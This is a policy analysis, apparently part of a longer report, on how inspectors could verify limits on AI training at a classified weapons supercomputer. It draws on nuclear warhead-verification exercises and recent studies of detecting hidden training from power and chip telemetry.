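No country had requested a challenge inspection by June 2022, 25 years after the chemical convention took effect, according to *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022) by the OPCW, which carries out the convention's inspections. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations, which Iran denied, but never requested a challenge inspection to settle the matter. Inspectors have only practiced the procedure. Britain held a practice challenge inspection in 1998, and an OPCW news list records a trial in the United States by August 2001.

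Britain and the United States have gone further by practicing inside working nuclear weapons plants. NNSA (2017) describes four exercises between 2002 and 2011, three at Burghfield in England and one at Pantex in Texas. A 1958 agreement allows the two countries to exchange nuclear secrets, so they could test methods knowing that a failed one would not cause a security breach.

In the first exercise, an American team visited the part of Burghfield where staff assemble and take apart warheads. The planners drew on earlier simulations of chemical challenge inspections. Minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust before the teams began to compromise. At Pantex in 2006, the hosts showed a British team every area it would need to monitor when workers dismantled a warhead. Both countries concluded that careful managed access could protect secrets in principle, but found that they could not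 have given the same access at an unclassified level. The visit worked partly because the visitors, unlike a Chinese inspector at Livermore, could lawfully see secrets.

The 2008 exercise avoided this problem by having a Livermore physicist stand in for an information barrier, a device that examines secret measurements and releases only an agreed result. Two allies can both trust such a person, but the United States and China would struggle to find one. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the last exercise, in 2010 and 2011, showed how easily even allied participants could lose confidence in the process.

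The exercises that Britain and Norway held at a mock weapons facility come closer to the situation at Livermore, because Norway has no nuclear weapons and could not lawfully receive British secrets. In June 2009, Norwegians playing the host let British inspectors in to watch the dismantling of the imaginary Odin bomb. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) lists the precautions. Inspectors gave up their phones and watches, simulated a change of clothes and went through a metal detector. They wrote on numbered notepads, which the hosts checked afterward. Host staff supplied all the equipment for the secure area and made the measurements while the inspectors watched.

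The inspectors came away highly confident that they had followed the declared objects from start to finish. The host was satisfied that it had revealed no secrets. But both sides found weaknesses:

- Inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff and had chances to take measurements unsupervised.
- Covers over the dismantling tools could have concealed a container for smuggling out material.
- Some of the seals began to peel off the painted walls.
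- No measurement could prove that the object was an Odin bomb in the first place.

The fourth weakness, which the participants called the initialization problem, has a close parallel at Livermore. An inspector could follow El Capitan's chips from delivery to disposal, as the British inspectors followed their containers, and still not know whether a particular job was a weapons simulation. The problem is somewhat easier for an AI agreement, because the inspector has to prove only that the job was not part of a forbidden training run, not that it was a weapons simulation.

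The two countries tried again in December 2010 at a British weapons site, with Britain as host. The planners told the host team to put security first and to respond to requests rather than offer help. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012), the hosts refused to provide maps or allow satellite positioning. Citing safety rules, they admitted only four inspectors at a time, for at most 75 minutes. They also wanted small groups because these were easier to control. Changing into protective clothing took up much of the inspectors' time.

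The Norwegian inspectors met the formal goals of the visit but had little confidence in the results. They could not work out which routes someone might have used to remove weapons material. The planners had changed the site and the task as well as the host's attitude, so the comparison with 2009 cannot isolate the effect of the host's attitude. But it suggests that a host can follow an agreed procedure and still leave inspectors almost as uncertain as before.

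All these exercises involved visits, but an 18-hour training run could easily take place between them. A later exercise at Sandia tested continuous monitoring of nuclear facilities instead, with about 40 participants from the United States, Britain, Norway and Sweden, according to the Norwegian Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority. A training limit would need similar monitoring, and inspectors would visit mainly to confirm what the equipment was attached to.

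### A visit to El Capitan

There is some evidence that outsiders can look at El Capitan without learning secrets. Reporters saw the machine up close around its dedication in January 2025. It was still doing unclassified work, so the visit did not test how well the laboratory could protect a secret simulation. But the racks, cables and cooling pipes look the same whatever the chips are calculating. Inspectors could probably see as much today if the host turned off the screens and kept sensors out.

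Inspectors would want more than a visual inspection. The table lists five steps they might take and shows which of the host's five possible claims, from "no AI chips" to "no training of a general-purpose model", each step would help support.

| Step | What it would show | What the host would hide | Claim it would help to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the processors | The most computing the machine could do | Screens, and any data left in an opened node | No AI chips, on a machine without them; a FLOP limit, on a machine too slow to break it |
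| Trace the cables | Whether other computers share the work | Encryption equipment and where secure lines lead | A FLOP limit, by showing that the count is complete |
| Check the power feeds | Whether known meters record all the electricity | Rapid readings that might identify a program | A FLOP limit, by exposing uncounted chips |
| Examine the storage | How much data the machine can keep | File names, sizes and contents | None, unless the inspector can see the files |
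| Interview staff | Whether anyone admits knowing of a violation | Everything outside the agreed questions | Any of the five, depending on the question |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, without waiting for new technology. At El Capitan, they could count the nodes from outside and open a random sample to check what was in them. Suppose the laboratory had secretly put faster chips into 1 percent of the nodes. The chance of finding at least one altered node among 300 would be:

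1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 95 percent

The host could shut down each chosen node and clear its memory before anyone opened it. The inspector would lose nothing, because the purpose is to identify the chips. An accurate count would almost rule out a violation on a machine as slow as Britain's Vulcan, but not on El Capitan, whose declared chips are more than enough to break the draft treaty's ban.

Inspectors would examine the cables to see whether the count had missed anything. They would also check that El Capitan was not connected to Tuolumne, its neighbor in the data center, although an extra cable would be hard to notice in El Capitan's dense network. The laboratory would not want to reveal the routes of the secure lines to Los Alamos and Sandia, but it might declare how much data the lines could carry. That would help inspectors judge whether several sites could train a model together.

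An undeclared cluster could also be hidden behind a wall. Baker and colleagues note that IAEA inspectors visit nuclear facilities during construction to look for hidden rooms and pipes, and suggest doing the same at data centers. It is too late to do this for El Capitan, but inspectors might still be able to do it for Mission, the classified machine planned at Los Alamos.

Hidden chips would also need electricity. Baker and colleagues recommend looking for concealed power cables and unmetered backup generators, and comparing the measured power with the cooling equipment and the heat it removes. The laboratory could allow most of this, because the location of a transformer reveals nothing about a warhead. An inspector could then confirm that all of El Capitan's electricity passed through known meters.

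Storage would be the least useful thing to inspect from outside. A partly trained model would take up only a tiny share of El Capitan's storage. File names and sizes might reveal it, but someone cheating could rename it to look like a simulation's restart file. The laboratory would refuse to open the files. It would also have good reason to withhold the list of names and sizes, since the sizes of restart files could suggest how detailed its simulations were.

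After these four steps, the inspectors would know how much computing El Capitan could have done, but not how much of its computing was training. The host would then have to give them some other proof. It might offer job records without names, but these would not show whether many small jobs belonged to the same training run.

Inspectors could randomly select chip-hours as well as rooms, and ask the host to prove that each chip was not training a model at the time. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 0.2 percent of El Capitan's chip-hours in a year, so inspectors would have to check about 1,440 chip-hours a year to have a 95 percent chance of selecting a forbidden run of that size at least once. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, 13 would be enough. Permitted training would also turn up in the sample, so inspectors would have to investigate a hit before treating it as a violation.

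The laboratory could not show inspectors its secret code to prove that it was complying with limits on AI training, so managed access depends on some way to recognize training without reading the code.

### Interviews and reporting by staff

The people who run El Capitan know what it has been used for. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues are less sure. They consider these methods simple and ready to use, but think their reliability depends on how many people take part in a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

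The exercises at Burghfield and Pantex tested two ways of answering inspectors' questions. At Burghfield in 2002, after a briefing on what to protect, staff talked fairly freely within set limits. The Americans questioned them closely, but nobody revealed anything sensitive. At Pantex in 2006, staff gave scripted answers that the plant had reviewed in advance, and the British visitors at first wondered whether they were talking to real employees. They became more confident as they got more information. Livermore would probably choose scripts, because a slip in front of a Chinese inspector would do harm that one in front of an ally would not, although staff could recite a false script as easily as a true one.

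Baker and colleagues suggest limiting interviews to questions that both sides have agreed on. In the narrowest version, interviewers would ask an employee only whether they know of any undeclared AI training run above the limit on the machine. The employee could answer only yes or no, and neither answer would reveal anything about a warhead.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors ask the question in a nearby building that they have secured against eavesdropping. The laboratory would regularly send relevant employees there, and every visit would last the same length of time, so that nobody drew attention by staying to talk. Employees could tell the laboratory afterward if an inspector had asked anything else. Inspectors would also need to know that the laboratory was sending the right people. Baker and colleagues suggest checking this against publications and social media, but that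 would work poorly for weapons scientists who publish little, and the laboratory would be reluctant to hand over a full staff list.

A yes from one employee could justify a closer look, such as a larger sample of chip-hours, but it would not prove a violation, because the employee might be mistaken or have a grudge. Baker and colleagues suggest financial rewards for whistleblowers, but only when other evidence confirms the report.

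American staff who spoke to foreign inspectors without clear permission would take a serious legal risk. The Atomic Energy Act allows a life sentence for passing on Restricted Data with intent to help a foreign country, and up to ten years for doing so with reason to believe the data would be used that way. The fact that a laboratory had trained a chatbot would probably not be Restricted Data, but the laboratory might have classified it for another reason, and an employee could not safely guess whether it had. American whistleblower laws provide channels to inspectors general and Congress, but not to foreign inspectors.

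Each party would therefore need a law allowing staff to answer the agreed question and forbidding anyone to punish them for it. Such a law would reassure an employee who had discovered a rogue project. It would be much less reassuring to an employee who knew that the government itself had ordered the violation. That employee might need asylum abroad, which Baker and colleagues also consider.

The case for relying on staff is that large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers on three well-known models or model families. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many of the people who maintained the computers. If each person who knew of a violation had the same independent chance p of reporting it, the chance that at least one of n people would do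 so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows a secret has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that it gets out is 94 percent when 287 people know it and 18 percent when 20 people do.

Weapons laboratories could probably limit both how many people know a secret and how likely each person is to report it. They investigate staff before hiring them, divide work so that few people see all of it, and teach everyone not to ask about projects they don't need to know about. If the chance of a report fell to 0.1 percent per person, a secret shared by 287 people would have only a 25 percent chance of coming out. The chances would not be independent, because the same security briefing or fear would silence many people at once.

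A laboratory could also need far fewer people than a company. Baker and colleagues counted developers who were designing new models, whereas a laboratory could copy a published method and reuse software from its permitted AI work. Some of the staff involved might believe the run was also permitted. Baker and colleagues also expect AI systems to take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could disclose the run.

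The historical evidence on whether insiders keep nuclear secrets is mixed. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people, most of whom did not know that they were helping to build an atomic bomb. Yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear center at Dimona, described its secret weapons work to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison, a punishment that would discourage others.

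Staff reports would therefore be most useful against a long and ambitious project. An attempt to overtake the AI companies could occupy much of El Capitan for a year, and hundreds of weapons designers would notice their simulations waiting in a queue. They could suspect a problem without knowing anything about AI. But an 18-hour run that copied an existing model might involve a few dozen people, and the designers could easily mistake it for maintenance.

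## Measuring secret work and reporting only yes or no

An instrument might detect a short training run that staff missed or kept quiet about. But it would have to measure a weapons computer closely to recognize training, and its recordings would contain traces of warhead simulations. Warhead inspectors have a similar problem, because a detector that can identify a warhead also records details of its design. Arms-control scientists therefore developed information barriers, sealed devices that display only an agreed result, such as yes or no.

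### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted to let the two countries place material from weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring while it was still in classified form, as Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative*. Inspectors could not see the material's shape or exact composition, so the device tested for agreed properties, called attributes. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, list three: the object contains plutonium, the plutonium weighs more than 2 kilograms, and it has less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239. An inspector who saw an object pass the second test would not learn whether it held 3 kilograms or 5.

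The initiative ended in 2002, but Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think the model agreement it produced could still be useful. Russian weapons scientists finished the device with help from Los Alamos and Livermore. In June 2009 they demonstrated it at Sarov to an American and Russian audience, using plutonium samples of several kilograms.

Unlike an attribute test, a template test can identify a particular type of warhead, because it compares an object's radiation with a recording from a reference warhead. Sandia's template system needs only 16 numbers, one for each band of gamma-ray energy, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020). But the comparison can't show that a warhead is real if the host supplied a fake reference, a weakness that *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification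 technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) attributes to every template method. Yan and Glaser describe choosing the reference at random from warheads on deployed missiles, where a country would have little reason to keep fakes.

Both kinds of device record secrets that someone then has to protect. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads without recording any secrets. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested it with detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. The method works as follows:

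1. The host privately sends neutrons through an object and counts the bubbles in each detector behind it.
2. The host prepares fresh detectors that already contain the missing bubbles. If the agreed total is 1,200 and the object would let through enough neutrons for 500, the host starts that detector at 700.
3. The inspector decides at random which prepared set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind each warhead under inspection.
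4. The host exposes them all to neutrons. Behind a matching warhead, every detector ends up with about 1,200 bubbles, as it would if nothing had stood in the way.

The inspector could have predicted that result, so it reveals nothing about the design. A warhead that differs from the reference leaves a visible pattern. The random choice prevents the host from reliably pairing a fake warhead with detectors prepared to match it. Suppose there are ten warheads including the reference, nine are fakes with matching detectors, and the test misses a mismatch 10 percent of the time. The host would escape one round of testing with probability:

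1/10 + 0.1 × 9/10 = 0.19

Further rounds would lower this. The experiment used patterns of aluminum and steel cubes under a hood instead of warheads, and measured them from only one angle. It could confirm a matching pattern and tell it apart from altered ones.

### Two sides that distrust the same device

The host wants to be sure that an electronic information barrier has no hidden memory or transmitter, and the inspector wants to be sure that the host has not rigged it to display yes whatever it measures. Each would like to take the device apart in private, but the other could no longer trust it afterward. Once the device has measured a warhead, the host will not let it leave the site. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the Vienna research center VCDNP, lists the authentication of instruments among the problems the initiative left unresolved.

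Random selection helps here too. If a manufacturer makes 20 identical devices, the inspector can take several home to dismantle, the host can dismantle several others, and the two can use one of the rest. American laboratories did something similar between 2005 and 2008, building a device from commercial parts that they chose at random and bought without revealing their purpose. Both sides can also test a device on an unclassified source whose properties they know. Even so, Philippe and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a trusted electronic barrier had proved difficult to build.

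### A sealed analyzer for a supercomputer

Attribute tests are easier to adapt to computing than template tests. A warhead stays much the same from one inspection to the next, but a laboratory keeps changing its simulations, so no single run could serve as a reference for the rest. A limit on training resembles an attribute with a threshold. The device would test for "less than 10^24 FLOP of training" instead of "more than 2 kilograms of plutonium".

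This attribute is harder to test because the inspector needs evidence that something is absent. A warhead inspector can measure one container on one day, but the sensors at Livermore would have to cover all 44,544 of El Capitan's chips throughout the year.

Baker and colleagues describe three sources of data for such a device. Security features inside the chips could record what they do. Network taps could copy the data that chips exchange. Sensors outside the chips could measure physical effects such as power use. The chips' records would be the most informative, but the inspector would have to trust chips that the host controls. A network tap on El Capitan would copy weapons data directly, because the machine's nodes exchange parts of the simulation. The host might allow a tap that recorded only the size and timing of messages. A power sensor would collect less, and the inspector could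 supply it.

A sealed analyzer would combine these readings and discard them after use. It should also answer rarely, because a yes or no every five minutes would give a foreign government more than 100,000 answers a year, from which it could work out when the laboratory trained models. An analyzer that kept a secret running total and answered once a month would give only 12 answers a year.

### Accounting for chip time without the code

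In an ordinary AI data center, the inspector could use compute accounting. The host declares its work, the inspector confirms the declarations, and the two check that this work explains nearly all the chip time. Baker and colleagues discuss three methods:

- **Chip-hours.** Meters show how long the chips were busy. The inspector assumes that they worked as efficiently as AI chips can in practice, and the host has to account for that many operations.
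- **Power.** The inspector uses the chips' power draw and energy efficiency to estimate how many operations they performed, then assumes that nearly all of these were useful work on a model.
- **Physical signatures.** The inspector finds out what the declared work should look like in the sensor data, and checks that the recordings match.

A weapons laboratory that honestly declared every simulation would still fail the first method. If its codes ran at 5 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak, while efficient training could reach 35 percent, the declared simulations would leave six-sevenths of the expected operations unexplained.

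The second method depends on how much energy an operation takes. Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.79 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on an Nvidia A100, depending mostly on the number format. The energy for one operation at the high end could power about 25 at the low end. Unless the inspector could check which format a weapons code used, the host could claim to be running physics calculations in an energy-intensive format while running many more AI calculations in a low-energy one.

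Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a form of the third method. A sensor recorded the current supplied to one Nvidia H200 chip for 23.4 hours while the chip ran a small AI model, trained it or sat idle. The detection program learned only from recordings of permitted work (running the model and idling). It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

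This worked because the recordings of permitted work were complete and honest. When they left out a permitted activity, the monitor was in alarm almost constantly during that activity, which an inspector would notice. When they included training, the monitor could miss later training without warning. Kimpson concludes that the inspector must witness the recordings, and compares them to the reference warhead in a template test. A foreign inspector at Livermore could watch a job run but could not confirm that it was a weapons simulation.

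Other steps in compute accounting fail for the same reason. Without the code, an inspector cannot calculate how many operations the declared work needed, check that work for hidden training, or rerun a sample of it. A sealed computer that both governments trusted could in principle rerun the job without revealing it, but Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". The laboratory would also have to load its weapons code and inputs onto hardware that a foreign government had helped to design.

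Baker and colleagues briefly discuss non-AI work in Appendix A.7. The host could move the work to chips that do not specialize in AI, but Livermore would then lose much of El Capitan's speed. The host could instead do the same task with a neural network, so that the methods for checking AI would apply, but designers would then have to replace the codes they use to certify warheads. The inspector could also develop a method for checking that type of simulation, though this would probably involve rerunning part of it. At a weapons laboratory, the inspector could not read the code or use methods that make no attempt at confidentiality.

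The remaining suggestion is to use data movement or the cluster's layout to classify the work as non-AI. El Capitan's layout suits both simulation and AI, so the inspector would have to rely on data movement or other physical traces of the work.

### Public stand-ins as reference patterns

A program that distinguishes training from simulation needs examples of both. Inspectors could record training on Tuolumne, which has the same chips as El Capitan. They could also record simulations there, using LULESH, Kripke and other public programs that imitate parts of weapons codes.

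These stand-ins would be of little use for a signature check, which flags all unfamiliar work. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip did non-AI work missing from the monitor's recordings. A monitor with recordings of only LULESH would probably react the same way to a real weapons code.

They would be more useful for a classifier, which learns how training differs from other work. Kimpson also tested a classifier that had seen examples of non-AI work, and it raised no alarms during the same test. But LULESH is a poor imitation of a complete simulation program, so a classifier might still mistake a weapons code for training. Livermore could check this in private and ask for an adjustment, but the inspector would not know whether the laboratory was reporting a real error or trying to stop the device from detecting training.

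### How well instruments recognize training

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) covers the widest range of hardware and disguises. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, using nine readings that the chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Sixty-five of the runs were scientific computing, including simulations of many interacting bodies. When they left each type of chip out of the classifier's training in turn, the classifier was at least 99.4 percent accurate on undisguised work on that type.

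The table compares this test with three others. In all four, researchers also played the part of a host trying to disguise training.

| Source | Measurement | Work compared with training | Result without disguise | Result with disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own readings, once a second | Running AI models, scientific computing, graphics and other work | 98.2% accuracy | 92% on average for unfamiliar disguises; 43–87% for the hardest |
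| *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* | Current to one H200 chip | Running AI models, 25 non-AI workloads | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Current to one H200 chip | Running an AI model, idling | At least 99.9% of periods detected | At least 99.9% of periods detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power draw of a data center | Running AI models | At least 96% of five-minute periods detected | At least 87% of runs detected within a day |

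None of these tests included anything close to a full weapons code, and none used AMD chips like El Capitan's. Evidence from networks is even weaker because Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-node test included no simulations.

The results against disguises are encouraging, but the researchers had far fewer resources than a government. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rates were lowest against disguises they designed after studying an earlier version of the detector. A weapons laboratory would also insist on studying the detector, to be sure that it leaked nothing, and what the laboratory learned could help it fool the detector.

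Disguising training also slows it down. The four disguises in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. A 69 percent reduction would stretch El Capitan's 18-hour run of 10^24 FLOP to about 58 hours, which would hardly deter a government. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about eight months instead of 76 days, and the weapons program could not use the machine during that time.

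### The error budget

To rule out a forbidden run, an inspector has to account for enough of El Capitan's roughly 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP a year that the unexplained remainder is smaller than the training limit. That allows about 0.2 percent of the year's computation to go unexplained under the draft treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP, or 21 percent with a limit of 10^26, the same shares as for time closed to inspection. Sensor failures and measurement errors both use up part of this allowance.

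Measuring total energy use is too imprecise to enforce the lower limit. Even the lowest figure that Kimpson and colleagues calculated for hidden work, 5.9 percent of a machine's peak capacity, would be about 8 × 10^25 operations a year on El Capitan. That is slightly below 10^26 but 80 times the threshold for the draft treaty's ban. For that precision, the inspector would have to rerun the declared work and know the chips' clock speed, which no available method can reliably establish from outside. Without the clock speed, the uncertainty would be about as large as the machine's whole capacity, so a meter that recorded only total energy could not enforce either limit at Livermore.

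A classifier could do better if it rarely mistook simulation for training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labeled about 3 percent of other work as training. At that rate, a year of honest work on El Capitan would appear to include about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of training. An inspector could tolerate this error under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but it is 15 times a limit of 10^24.

The same error rate determines what share of the classifier's flags would be correct. If the laboratory secretly performed one training run of 10^24 FLOP in a year, training would take up only about 0.2 percent of the chip time. The classifier would correctly flag almost all of that time and wrongly flag 3 percent of the rest, so about one flag in 16 would be correct. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, about nine flags in ten would be correct.

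Kimpson's monitor raises one false alarm every 8.8 hours, so putting one on every chip in El Capitan would produce about 5,000 false alarms an hour. Combining readings from many chips would help, because random errors would be scattered across the machine, whereas a large training run would affect thousands of chips together for hours. But some errors would not be random. If a weapons code resembled training, the classifier might flag it on every chip every time it ran. A forbidden run on 1 percent of the chips for 76 days would also be much harder to distinguish from false alarms.

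Permitted training would also use up the allowance. One hundred runs just below the draft treaty's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP would together use about as much computation as one run at the ban threshold. The analyzer would have to determine whether the runs were separate, or the parties would have to limit the laboratory's total training. A higher limit on training would ease all these problems.

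### What is ready

| Component | State of development | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters, cameras and seals | In use | A way to identify the work from meter readings |
| Chips' own readings | In use | Protection against a host that falsifies them |
| Current sensor with a classifier | Tested on single Nvidia chips | Tests on AMD chips, large machines and weapons codes |
| Training detector for a building's power supply | Tested on simulated data | Tests on a real data center |
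| Network taps for verification | Proposed | Suitable taps and a method of analysis |
| Trusted computer for rerunning secret work | Proposed | A design that both governments trust |
| Sealed yes-or-no analyzer | Prototypes for plutonium; proposed for computing | A design, and trials with secret simulations |

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research. They were more hopeful about a secure processor that could sit beside existing AI chips and check their activity, and thought developers could design and test one version in less than two years. To prevent tampering, its case could destroy the chip if anyone interferes. A laboratory that needs its computer to certify warheads would be wary of installing thousands of these processors.

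Weapons laboratories have cooperated on information barriers before, but usually by building the devices themselves, as the Russians did at Sarov. In August 2000 an American device at Los Alamos tested six plutonium attributes in front of Russian officials and displayed yes-or-no results. China's weapons academy completed a similar device in 2011. Inspectors had expected to use such instruments on weapons parts at a Russian storage site, but they never did, because Russia eventually decided to send only plutonium in unclassified form there.

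Livermore would therefore be more likely to accept a device that American engineers built to a shared design, with random checks by both sides, than one from Beijing. The device's location would matter too. A meter on the building's power supply could stay outside the computer room, though it would probably miss a forbidden run on 1 percent of the chips. Livermore would find sensors on each of El Capitan's more than 11,000 nodes much harder to accept, because they would put foreign-designed equipment beside chips processing Restricted Data.
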